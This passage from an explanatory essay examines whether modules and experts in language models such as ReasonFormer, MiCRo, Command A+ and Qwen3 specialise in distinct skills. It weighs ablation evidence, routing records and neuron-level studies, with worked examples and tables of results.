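A slightly altered example shows why testing each module alone misses this kind of error. Suppose a passage describes a northern war, fought in 1683-99, and a southern war, fought in 1618-22, and the question is which began later. The reader returns "1683-99" and "1618-22", which a reading test would mark as correct answers to when each war took place. The question writer then sends the calculator a query about whether 1683-99 is greater than 1618-22.

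ModularQA's own calculator would fail at this point. Suppose an engineer has replaced it with one that can evaluate any arithmetic expression. The new calculator treats the hyphens as minus signs and gets 1584 for the northern war and 1596 for the southern one. Since 1584 is smaller, the system answers that the southern war began later, when it actually began 65 years earlier.

The new calculator would also pass its tests when run alone, because 1683 minus 99 is 1584. Testing each module separately with more reading questions or sums would not expose the problem, since each meets its own standard. The error comes from an unwritten assumption about hyphens. To find it, an engineer has to test the calculator on the reader's actual output, or specify in advance that dates must be single years.

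With a text interface, the mistake is easy to find afterwards because the transcript shows two date ranges where there should be numbers. If ReasonFormer's facts module encoded a date in a form that its logic module misinterpreted, an inspector would have only hidden states to look at. Both modules might still pass their individual tests, because the shared decoder could have learned to read each module's format even if the other module had not.

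## Whether removing a module harms only its own skill

Testing modules separately can miss errors that appear only when they work together, as the example of the two wars showed. Ablation removes one module while the rest of the model keeps running, so it tests that module as part of the whole model.

Neuropsychologists reason the same way about brain damage. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere, which can badly impair language but leave formal reasoning intact. Zhong and colleagues did not remove ReasonFormer's named modules one at a time, so the evidence has to come from other models.

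### How to measure selectivity

A module is selective if removing it harms its own skill much more than any other skill. One way to put a number on this is

ratio = (largest harm to any other skill) / (harm to the module's own skill)

Suppose removing a logic module lowers a model's score by 12 points on logic, 3 on factual questions and 2 on reading. The ratio of the largest drop on another skill to the drop on logic is 3/12, or 0.25. If all three scores fell by 12 points, the ratio would be 1. The module would be important but not selective, since removing it would harm the other skills as much as logic.

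This number can mislead, because any removal does some damage and some skills are more fragile than others. *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers* (2026) reports that a model did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it could use only 75 per cent of its experts, and suggests that such cuts hurt mathematics more than performance on some tests of knowledge. A researcher who removed a quarter of the experts and saw only mathematics decline might think they had found the mathematics module. To avoid this mistake, the researcher also has to remove random sets of experts of the same size and count only the harm beyond what those removals cause.

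Removing the same number of experts can still disturb a model to very different degrees. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), blocking a single expert associated with time lowered the measured output probability by 33.7 per cent, and blocking one associated with places lowered it by 23.2 per cent. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but the model has at least one layer with more than a thousand experts, so a random one would almost never have run on the test prompts. Blocking the experts associated with cardinal numbers and with discourse also made almost no difference, because the router rarely selected them. A better control would remove random experts that process about as many tokens as the targeted ones.

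The result can also depend on what the researcher measures. Accuracy falls only when an answer flips from right to wrong, so loss is more sensitive. The loss for each token, in nats, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right option from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still picks that option and its accuracy stays the same, but its loss rises by 0.41 nats. Researchers often choose which experts to remove by running sample texts through the model, so they need to measure the harm on different texts. Otherwise, the result may only reflect quirks of the sample.

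A finding of no harm is also hard to interpret, because other parts may be able to do the removed part's work. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a test on OLMoE, a mixture of experts that runs eight experts per token in each layer. At the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight at a single layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, which means the probability of the correct token fell by less than about 8 per cent. At layer 15, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. An inspector who removed only one early expert would almost always conclude that it did nothing important.

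### MiCRo's four experts

The best evidence for modules with designed skills comes from MiCRo (Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners), the model based on four networks in the human brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues start from a small open model, such as Llama with one or three billion parameters, and copy each layer four times to make experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Each expert is a complete transformer layer with its own attention, whereas the experts in a standard mixture of experts have only a feed-forward part. At every layer, a router sends each token to one of the four experts.

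Training has three stages. The first trains only the experts, using 3,055 worked examples: 1,027 from mathematics, logic and physics, 1,028 from social reasoning and 1,000 from world knowledge. GPT-4o labelled each sentence of the worked answers with the expert it seemed to call for, and that expert processes the sentence's tokens. There are no separate examples for language, so the language expert learns from whichever sentences GPT-4o assigned to it. The second stage freezes the experts and trains the router on the same examples. The third trains the whole model on 939,000 general examples without expert labels.

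MiCRo has an advantage over ReasonFormer because it labels sentences rather than whole examples. A worked answer can switch between the world and logic experts from one sentence to the next, so the experts are trained to work together while they are still learning their own skills. ReasonFormer's router had to favour the same skill at all three steps of a pre-training example.

Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Removing the social expert slightly raised scores on both. Removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark, usually to chance level, though the drop on MATH was smaller.

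AlKhamissi and colleagues show the size of these drops in graphs rather than tables, but no drop can be larger than the intact model's score. The one-billion-parameter Llama version scores 34.7 per cent on GSM8K and only 4.6 per cent on MATH, so removing its logic expert can lower its MATH score by at most 4.6 points. The three-billion-parameter version scores 57.2 per cent on GSM8K and 13.0 per cent on MATH, so its scores can fall further, and it also did much worse on both benchmarks without its logic expert.

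They do give exact scores for models without the expert they judged least relevant to each test. For mathematics, they removed the social expert. The table compares these scores with those of the intact models. ToMi tests reasoning about other people's beliefs, EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world, and BBH is a mixed set of difficult tasks.

| Test | Llama version, intact | One expert removed | OLMo version, intact | One expert removed |
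|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.7 | 39.0 | 45.5 | 47.6 |
| MATH | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| ToMi | 59.2 | 58.1 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| EWoK | 58.3 | 59.1 | 60.4 | 59.3 |
| BBH | 29.8 | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| MMLU | 31.2 | 31.5 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

The Llama version's gains in mathematics are the clearest changes, and most of the others are about a point or less. Removing a quarter of a model's experts did not harm it, so the damage from removing the logic expert is not just the effect of removing any expert.

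The gain itself is weaker evidence that the social expert specialises in social reasoning. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) tested a mixture of experts without named skills and found that removing the expert that contributed least to GSM8K raised the model's accuracy slightly above its usual 65 per cent, although removing the five that contributed least lowered it by 4 per cent on average. The study also found an expert comparable to MiCRo's language expert. Removing it cut average accuracy over all tasks by 16 per cent, while removing all the others in its layer made no significant difference. So a model can develop both a part that its overall performance depends on and a part it does slightly better without, even when nobody has tried to build in skills. MiCRo's logic expert is more interesting, because removing it greatly reduces performance in the area it was trained for.

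### What the language expert's removal means

Removing MiCRo's language expert clearly harms other skills too. The router sends most tokens to this expert in the early layers, so removing it leaves those layers with experts that have rarely processed text at that depth. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare this early routing to the brain, where language areas process a sentence before other areas reason about it.

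MiCRo's language expert is modelled on a brain network whose loss, according to the paper, can leave general reasoning unimpaired, but MiCRo does very poorly on reasoning benchmarks without it. These benchmarks may not distinguish being unable to reason from being unable to read the question. A person with severe language loss would also fail a mathematics test written as stories, and the score fell least on MATH, which uses more symbols and fewer words than GSM8K. Either way, someone who switched off this expert would learn little about which tasks need language in particular.

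### Labels on the tests

The results were less consistent on two broader benchmarks, MMLU and BBH. GPT-4o sorted the subtasks into groups corresponding to the four experts, and some groups depended on an expert other than their own. For example, removing the world expert also significantly harmed performance on BBH's social group. In the OLMo version, removing single experts had less clear effects on these benchmarks.

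The way tests are grouped may partly explain the results, because even a perfectly selective module will seem unselective if a test has the wrong label. BBH's social group consists of tasks on recommending films, judging whether statements about sport are plausible, detecting sarcasm, and working out who is telling the truth from a chain of claims about who lies. The first two need facts about the world, and the last is a logic puzzle. Worked physics examples are in the logic set for training, but MMLU's physics questions are in the world group for testing.

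*Atomic MathReasoner* (2026) has a related problem with narrower skills. It combines experts for skills such as algebra, geometry and backward reasoning, and reports scores with each one removed. Removing the expert for conceptual understanding lowers the overall score from 56.4 to 52.7. The average on logic falls by 4.4 points, not much more than the overall drop of 3.7, so this expert seems to matter for most kinds of problems. Removing the algebra expert lowers the overall score only to 55.7, and removing the geometry or topology expert changes it very little. These small effects could mean that the other experts can do geometry and topology, or that the tests contain few such problems. A drop in the geometry score alone would be evidence that removing the geometry expert harms only its own skill, but the overall score can hide such a drop.

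### Controls that MiCRo's ablations lack

Neither the main MiCRo ablations nor those in the appendix compare the results with random removals of equal size. Comparing the logic and social experts partly makes up for this, since they are the same size. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced performance in mathematics, while removing the social expert reduced it little or not at all. But the logic expert handles most of the tokens in a MATH problem and the social expert handles few, so removing the logic expert forces far more tokens onto a path they would not normally take.

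AlKhamissi and colleagues had a suitable model for checking this. To test whether specialisation affects accuracy, they trained a second model with the same architecture and examples, but assigned the sentences to experts at random in the first stage. They could have removed the expert this model used most on mathematics problems and compared the damage with the damage to MiCRo. They explain on the project's website that they did remove experts from both models, but to look for higher scores. For the subtasks of MMLU and BBH, they report the best result with at most one expert removed. That figure can never be lower than the intact model's score, so it doesn't measure selective harm.

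The benchmark ablations also measure only accuracy, and the examples used to train the experts include 100 problems from GSM8K, one of the two mathematics tests. Removing the logic expert lowers accuracy on MATH too, so it is unlikely that the expert had merely learned the style of GSM8K.

The training method does not always produce specialised experts. When AlKhamissi and colleagues copied only the feed-forward parts and let all four experts share one attention part, the experts specialised as intended in the one-billion-parameter Llama version, but not in the three-billion-parameter version or in a 1.7-billion-parameter version based on SmolLM2, another small open model. They judged specialisation by which experts the router chose. An engineer could therefore follow the same three stages and give the experts the same names, but have no expert whose removal would harm only one skill.

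### Six expert families in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) ran a much larger test with the missing controls in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*. They tested whether some experts in Cohere's Command A+ form modules for particular languages or abilities, even though the model's designers had not assigned skills to them. Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for each token. In each mixture layer, the router picks eight of 128 experts per token, and one additional shared expert always runs.

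The researchers ran labelled texts through the model and recorded which experts the router used. For each of six categories (Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general reasoning), they selected the 16 experts whose use rose most for that kind of text and called them a family. They pre-registered the families and their predictions, fixing both before removing any experts so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

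To remove a family, they prevented the router from choosing its experts, and the router picked eight others instead. A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

1. Removing it harmed its own category more than removing 16 random experts did. The threshold was the average harm over about ten random sets, plus two standard deviations.
2. The largest harm to any other category was at most one third of the harm to its own.

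For the second condition, they compared languages only with languages and abilities only with abilities. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, on texts they had not used to choose the families.

| Family removed | Harm to its own category | Threshold from random sets | Largest harm elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
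| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

Arabic passes easily, because the largest harm elsewhere is 0.43 and a third of 1.80 is 0.60. A rise of 1.80 nats means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token in Arabic fell to about a sixth of its earlier value. Code narrowly fails, because the harm to mathematics is 0.17 and a third of 0.49 is about 0.16. General reasoning fails the first condition, because removing its experts did no more damage than removing random ones could.

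By these figures, Arabic, Spanish and mathematics are modules. But Spanish passes by only 0.002 and code misses by only 0.009, so Salomone and colleagues applied a stricter test that allows for sampling error. They estimated a 95 per cent range for each figure and required the top of the range for harm elsewhere to be below a third of the bottom of the range for harm to the family's own category. Only Arabic passes this test. Mathematics fails because the bottom of its own range is 0.33, a third of which is 0.11. The estimated harm to general reasoning, 0.08, is below that, but the top of its range is not.

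### How the verdict changes with the measurement

The result for Spanish depends on the choice of texts. On passages from FLORES-200, a collection of translated texts, removing the Spanish family mostly harmed Spanish. On Wikipedia articles, it also raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, right up to the limit. The two families share two experts, but Salomone and colleagues did not test whether these caused the harm. When they repeated the experiment on a version of the model that stores its weights more precisely, Spanish went from passing by 0.002 to failing by 0.015. Arabic passed again with almost the same figures.

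For mathematics, the result depends on the metric. The figures in the table measure the probability the model assigns to the correct solution, and by this measure removing the mathematics family does little harm to general reasoning. When the model had to solve problems itself, the removal lowered its accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, the test of general reasoning. The ratio of the general loss to the mathematics loss is then 0.69, more than twice the limit.

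Salomone and colleagues explain that the two metrics require different amounts of reasoning. The model has to reason to answer an MMLU-Pro question, and it may need some of the same experts for this as for mathematics. Assigning a probability to a short answer it is given takes much less reasoning, so that metric doesn't reveal the overlap. This explanation is plausible, but the accuracy tests were small. The mathematics test had 25 problems, so the 16-point drop is a net loss of four.

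Removing the code experts did not change accuracy on 60 programming problems, but it raised the loss on the text of such problems by 1.29 nats and on mathematics problems by 0.62 nats. The experts evidently help the model process code, but 60 problems are too few to establish whether the model needs them to write it.

These results are a good reason to distrust any claim of modularity that rests on one test. They don't prove that Command A+ has only one module, because the method may miss others, partly because its second condition ignores the harm that random removals do to other categories. Removing the Spanish family harms Arabic by 0.43 nats, which is within the range for removing 16 random experts, where the threshold is 0.64 nats. Removing the mathematics family harms general reasoning by 0.08 nats, also below the random threshold of 0.19. Subtracting the average random harm from both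 sides of the comparison would be fairer, though it would also reduce the harm counted for each family's own category.

The families may also be cruder than the model's real divisions. Salomone and colleagues identify experts by number, such as 30 and 86, which Spanish and Arabic share, and appear to have switched off the experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer. But expert 30 in one layer is a different network from expert 30 in the next, and there is no particular reason to expect them to do similar work. If a family contains unrelated experts, removing it will harm unrelated skills too.

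To check that their method could detect structure, they applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model in which earlier researchers had found separate experts for languages and tasks. The method found the same separation. However, they report only which experts the router used, so we can't infer how often a real module would pass the one-third rule.

### Scattered neurons in ordinary models

Han and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about modularity. They looked for specialised neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward layers, in six dense models, which have no experts and range from 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover language, physical reasoning, social reasoning and formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and code. They expected the tasks within each domain to rely on one network in the human brain, although many of these tasks have not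 been tested on people.

Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron, the researchers calculated

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The activation is the neuron's output, and the gradient measures how much a small change in that output changes the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a neuron outputs 2.0 on the first sum and 0.5 on the second, and the gradient is 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if its output is the same on both sums or if the answer doesn't depend on that output.

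For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then tested these neurons on a different task. While the model worked on that task's original problem, they replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the alternative problem. If the neurons matter to the second task, the model should tend towards the wrong answer.

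| Source of the neurons | Number of tasks | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The losses are in percentage points. Each domain's neurons matter several times more to that domain than to the others. This pattern held in all six models and when the researchers selected anywhere from 0.05 to 5 per cent of the neurons. All sets of neurons in a model were the same size, so comparing domains controls for size at least as well as using random sets would.

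Formal reasoning dominates the overall average of 25.9 points because its 20 tasks make up 380 of the 580 ordered within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points within domains and 2.4 across them. That is still a large difference, but the figure for social reasoning, 7.9 points, is much lower than the overall average.

The ablation method could also exaggerate how selective the language neurons are. "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" have the same grammar, so a neuron that tracks grammar would have nearly the same activation on both. Swapping its activations between the two prompts would change almost nothing, even if the model needed that neuron to read the sum. Han and colleagues address this well by also setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation, which gave similar results.

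Tasks within a domain may share neurons because they look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples and a third to complete, and several of the arithmetic tasks differ mainly in whether they use digits or words. Han and colleagues found that similar wording could not explain all of the pattern. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. This is some evidence that the divisions between kinds of reasoning come with the ability to solve the problems.

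Tasks in different domains still share far more top neurons than chance would predict. On average, two tasks in the same domain have 12.9 per cent of their combined top neurons in common, compared with 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains. If the sets are equal in size, each task shares about 6 per cent of its top neurons with a task in another domain, whereas two random sets would share about 0.1 per cent.

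### How both results can be true

Salomone and colleagues found one module among six candidates, while Han and colleagues found a modular organisation in all six of their models. These results conflict much less than the papers' titles suggest, mainly because they concern different divisions.

Han and colleagues tested whether language is separate from formal reasoning, and formal reasoning from social reasoning. Salomone and colleagues made narrower comparisons, between individual languages such as Arabic and Spanish and between individual abilities such as code and mathematics. When removing the code family harmed mathematics, they counted it as evidence against code being modular. Under the first study's method, the same harm would have been an effect within formal reasoning, and so evidence for modularity. Han and colleagues also found that mathematics and code share many neurons. A model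 could easily have one broad region for formal reasoning without separate parts for code and mathematics, and such a model would produce both results.

The studies also removed parts of very different sizes. Sixteen of the 128 experts in a layer is 12.5 per cent, whereas Han and colleagues altered 0.1 per cent of neurons. Neurons with a common function may also be spread across experts. Suppose a layer has eight experts with 1,000 neurons each, and arithmetic depends on eight neurons, one in each expert. Switching off those eight neurons would harm arithmetic and little else, but switching off any one expert would remove only one of them, along with 999 neurons that do other things. Han and colleagues studied models without experts, so Command A+ may not be organised this way, but the "mixed" experts described earlier, which contain neurons specific to different domains, would fit this pattern.

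The tasks also differed. A sum with a single answer uses a narrow ability, which the matching alternative problem helps isolate. An MMLU-Pro question or a Wikipedia article draws on many abilities, so removing a module can do harm in more ways outside that module's category.

Finally, Salomone and colleagues judged each family by the worst harm it did elsewhere, while Han and colleagues averaged the harm over all the tasks in other domains. Suppose removing some neurons lowers the score by 26 points in their own domain, by 12.5 on one outside task and by nothing on four others. The average harm outside is 2.5 points, about 0.1 of the harm in their own domain. The worst harm outside is 0.48 of it, so the neurons fail the one-third rule. The average is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a model is organised in general, but the worst case matters more to someone who plans to switch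 off a part and rely on everything else.

For ReasonFormer, the distance between skills is probably the most important of these differences. Its modules for logic and natural language inference have overlapping skills, as do those for facts, named entities and simple question answering. The skills within each group are related more like code and mathematics than like grammar and arithmetic, so they are among the least likely to fail separately. MiCRo's skills are further apart, and its clearest selective effect was in mathematics, which depends mostly on the logic expert and little on the social expert.

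## Whether the routing record explains the answer

The router produces the routing record while the model answers, so the record, unlike an ablation, needs no extra run of the model. Zhong and colleagues base their claim of improved interpretability on this record.

The routing record accurately shows which modules ran and with what weights. It explains the answer only if the modules' names describe what they did on that question and the weights reflect how much the answer depended on each one. For a person to catch mistakes with it, the record must also look different when the reasoning goes wrong.

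### ReasonFormer's published routes

Zhong and colleagues published the route for one question from each of three datasets. The CommonsenseQA question is where you would find magazines alongside other works, and the answer is a bookstore. In the question from aNLI, the dataset for inference between sentences, Barry is a troublemaker and his colleague Julie ends up embarrassed, and the model has to choose what probably happened in between. For the HotpotQA question, the model has to name the fight song of the university whose main campus is in Lawrence.

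| Dataset | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | general 0.99 | facts 0.97 | general 0.65, question answering 0.35 |
| aNLI | general 0.99 | general 0.7, named entities 0.3 | general 0.7, language inference 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | general 0.97 | question answering 0.7, general 0.3 | general 0.6, question answering 0.4 |

(Where the table has only one module, the other one had a weight of 0.03 or less.)

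Zhong and colleagues conclude that common-sense questions draw on facts and question answering, that aNLI draws on named entities and language inference, and that multi-hop questions use the question-answering module repeatedly. Their summary leaves out the general module, which has the highest weight in seven of the nine steps and about two thirds of the weight overall. In the aNLI example, it has at least 70 per cent of the weight at every step. Because the general module was trained on examples of all five skills, an inspector can't tell from its name what kind of reasoning took place.

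The routes differ between datasets, and fine-tuning must have produced much of the difference. Skill pre-training had trained the router to pair one named module with the general module at every step, but after fine-tuning the router used the facts module almost alone at the second step of the magazine question. Zhong and colleagues report that average weights over the whole evaluation sets show the same trend, though they don't give the averages. Someone who saw only the routing record could perhaps guess which dataset a question came from.

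It is harder to tell what the model did with the question. To work out why Julie was embarrassed, a person would guess the cause of an event, which the logic module was trained to do on sentences containing "due to". None of the three published routes includes the logic module. The general module may have guessed the cause instead, but an inspector who took the module names literally would conclude that the model used no logic.

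The HotpotQA route looks more convincing because it uses the question-answering module twice, and the question has two parts, finding the university and then its fight song. But if the passages mention only one fight song, the model could have picked it without first identifying the university, and it might still have taken the same route.

### Weight and contribution

Suppose two modules run in the same step, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and each outputs two numbers for a certain token. The first outputs (2, 0) and the second (0, 4). The weighted sum is

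0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 4) = (1.4, 0) + (0, 1.2) = (1.4, 1.2)

The two modules contribute nearly equal amounts, 1.4 and 1.2, although their weights make the first seem more than twice as important as the second. If the second module had output (0, 6), it would have contributed 1.8, more than the first, but the routing record would have been the same.

Even the modules' contributions aren't enough to identify which module the answer depended on. If the decoder's choice between two answers depends only on the second number, the module with a weight of 0.3 determines that choice. ReasonFormer's stop gate can also suppress a whole step, so a module can have a weight of 0.97 in a step that barely affects the answer.

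Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, make a similar point about mixtures of experts. When the router selects an expert, the expert gets an opportunity to process the token, but its output may be close to zero. They therefore measure

contribution = routing weight × length of the expert's output

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For the two modules above, this gives 1.4 and 1.2. Engineers could easily add this figure to a routing record. It measures how far an expert moved the hidden state, though, and the answer may not depend on that movement.

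*From Observation to Intervention* directly tests whether routing statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. The researchers examined five layers in each of three mixture-of-experts models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite). They calculated four statistics for every expert over a large body of text: how often the router picks it, its average weight when picked, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the active experts by one of these statistics. They removed the top expert and measured the rise in loss, then did the same with the bottom one.

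If a statistic tracks importance, removing the top expert should do more harm. The researchers expressed the difference as

*d* = average difference in harm / standard deviation of the differences

*d* stayed below 0.23 in all 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, and none passed the tests for a reliable positive effect. Salomone and colleagues had a similar result with Command A+. They used routing statistics to choose general-reasoning experts, but found these no more important than randomly chosen experts.

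These four statistics are averages, whereas a routing record contains the weight for each token. The researchers tested that weight separately in the same 15 layers, and it reliably predicted harm in only one, the last layer of OLMoE (*d* = 0.231). If the differences followed a bell curve, the expert with the highest weight would matter more than the one with the lowest in about 59 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

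Redundancy may be the main reason. In OLMoE's earlier layers, removing most of the active experts barely affects the model's performance, so no statistic could be much help in identifying which one matters. The margin of error on each *d* was also about 0.14, so small effects can't be ruled out. An expert that makes little difference at one token might still matter over a whole answer. ReasonFormer's weights could be more informative, since it runs only two modules at a time and each is three layers deep. A researcher could test this by removing the modules in a published route and checking whether the answer changes.

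The researchers compare routing statistics with attention weights, which people have also used to explain individual predictions. Jain and Wallace had earlier found that attention weights do not predict how a model's prediction changes when someone alters the corresponding input.

### What the names in a record describe

The expert names in MiCRo's routing record are better supported than the module names in ReasonFormer's. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave MiCRo 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for a separate study. The more a sentence concerned someone's mental state, the more likely the router was to choose the social expert. The correlation was 0.7, so the ratings account for about half of the variation in the routing (0.7² = 0.49). Ratings for physical objects and places correlated with use of the world expert. Ratings for grammar and plausibility correlated with use of the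 language expert, mainly in the early layers.

These ratings came from people, which matters because GPT-4o had assigned MiCRo's training sentences to experts. GPT-5 wrote the questions for another routing test from the same descriptions of the four brain networks, so agreement on that test could partly reflect similarities in how language models label text as "social".

But a six-word sentence gives the model no problem to solve. The correlation shows that the router recognises subject matter, perhaps from words like "angry" or "believes". It doesn't show whether the social expert then works out what someone believes. The ratings also included nothing relevant to logic, so they don't test whether the logic expert, which has the clearest ablation results, is accurately named.

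AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked inside the experts, using tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. Each test compares responses to two kinds of text and finds the units that respond most selectively to one of them. The units for demanding problems were mostly in the logic expert. The units for language were in the language expert in early layers, but in the world expert in later ones. The test for reasoning about other people's minds picked out the social expert less clearly, although it did better in the larger model. That test has only ten pairs of texts, so it may be too small to give a clear result. So far, there is better evidence that the router sends social sentences to the social expert than that the expert specialises in understanding them.

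If a model's experts weren't designed for particular skills, researchers have to work out what each expert does after training, and they disagree about whether each has a single role. Herbst and colleagues think that most do. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it contributed most and asked a language model to describe its role in one sentence. They describe one OLMoE expert as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another as completing the rules of role-playing games. A second language model used each description to separate 10 passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which it was not. With most descriptions, it achieved an F₁ score above 0.8.

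They also wrote new sentences to test the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for instance, one expert was expected to become active at "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the tested expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select the tested expert 80 per cent of the time.

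Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reach a different conclusion. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into simpler features that people can often describe. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predict when the router will choose it, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all its features in one group. In the two models they tested, an expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with about 17 for random features. For example, one expert responds both to a type of instruction in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

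Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such odd combinations. Unrelated subjects rarely come up together, so they can share an expert without much interference. Load balancing also spreads each document's tokens across many experts, which EMO's training avoids.

When Lasy and colleagues tried Herbst and colleagues' method, its descriptions scored 0.38 on one model and 0.31 on the other. Their own descriptions, which list several roles for each expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 0.8, because Herbst and colleagues tested their descriptions on passages in which the expert was at its most active, and half the passages were positive examples. Answering "active" every time would score 0.67 on that test, but only 0.26 on Lasy and colleagues' test.

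The stricter test is more relevant to reading a routing record, because the record lists every selection, not just those where an expert contributes most. If the LaTeX expert appears in the record for a recipe, its name doesn't help an inspector. Herbst and colleagues may still be right about what experts do when they contribute most, so an inspector could avoid some mistakes by ignoring entries with small contributions.

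Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, agree that single experts have several unrelated roles, but they find the sequence of experts that a token passes through more meaningful. They traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons that introduce something, those in times of day and those in Python code took visibly different paths. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they grouped tokens that had the same top expert at each of nine middle layers. The tokens in a group often shared a meaning across languages, such as "overseas" and two Chinese words for it.

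Ye and colleagues explain that each router responds to only a small part of the hidden state, and that this part changes from layer to layer. A single choice of expert therefore gives only rough information about a token's role, but a sequence of choices can identify the role quite precisely, as a series of yes-or-no questions can identify an object.

The drawback is that a model with 32 experts per layer has 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths through nine layers, even counting only the top expert in each. ReasonFormer chooses two of six modules at each of three steps, which allows 15³, or 3,375, combinations. A person could learn to read ReasonFormer's records, whereas the nine-layer records would require software but might distinguish far more kinds of processing. The groups that Ye and colleagues found also concern a word's meaning or its role in the sentence, and don't show how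 a model reached a conclusion.

### Reading the kind of step from the router

The best evidence that routing reflects reasoning comes from *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026). The study divided Qwen3-30B-A3B's written solutions to 330 mathematics problems into about 79,000 sentences and clauses. GPT-5.5 labelled each one as planning, execution (working something out), restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion.

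In one problem, a man travels in the same direction as a 2 km/h current at 12 km/h, and the model must find his speed against the current. Calculating his speed in still water as 12 − 2 = 10 km/h counts as execution. A remark that the model should try another method would be planning, and a doubt about the calculation would be reflection.

Wang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict a single token's label from what the model computed for that token. The table gives the average F₁ over the six behaviours.

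| What the classifier uses | Numbers per token | F₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always predicts the commonest behaviour) | 0 | 0.096 |
| Router scores from one layer | 128 | 0.608 |
| Router scores from nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Hidden state from the best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Hidden states from nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |

The router scores predict behaviour as well as the full hidden state does, but only when the classifier combines scores from nine layers. Scores from a single layer do about five points worse. Routers calculate their scores from the hidden state, so the scores cannot contain information that the hidden state lacks, but the nine-layer scores keep nearly all of its information about behaviour.

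The classifiers relied on more than giveaway phrases such as "Wait". When labelling whole sentences and clauses, they reached 0.709 using router scores but only 0.566 using word frequencies. Using router scores without the first five tokens of each sentence, they still reached 0.677.

These scores cover all 128 experts in a layer, including the 120 that the router did not choose, so they contain more information than a routing record does. A classifier that used only the experts chosen in four layers still scored 0.701 on whole sentences. It scored 0.561 when Wang and colleagues tested it on a subject it had not been trained on.

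To test whether particular experts keep the same associations across datasets, the researchers collected solutions from six datasets covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. For each behaviour, such as reflection, they found the ten experts in a layer whose use rose most during that behaviour in one dataset, then used those experts to identify it in another. They measured the chance that a random sentence with the behaviour would rank above a random sentence without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.768. Reflection was the easiest to recognise, at 0.863. Execution, which contains the calculations and deductions, was much harder, at 0.631, so these experts are less useful for inspecting those steps than for identifying when the model is checking its work.

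Wang and colleagues also blocked the experts associated with a behaviour while the model was working. They tested four models on four sets of problems in mathematics, science and cryptography. Blocking these experts reduced the number of generated tokens in all 16 combinations of model and problem set, by a median of 30.4 per cent. Accuracy stayed the same or rose in 14 combinations and fell by no more than half a percentage point in the other two. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen experts made the answers longer in 14 of the 16.

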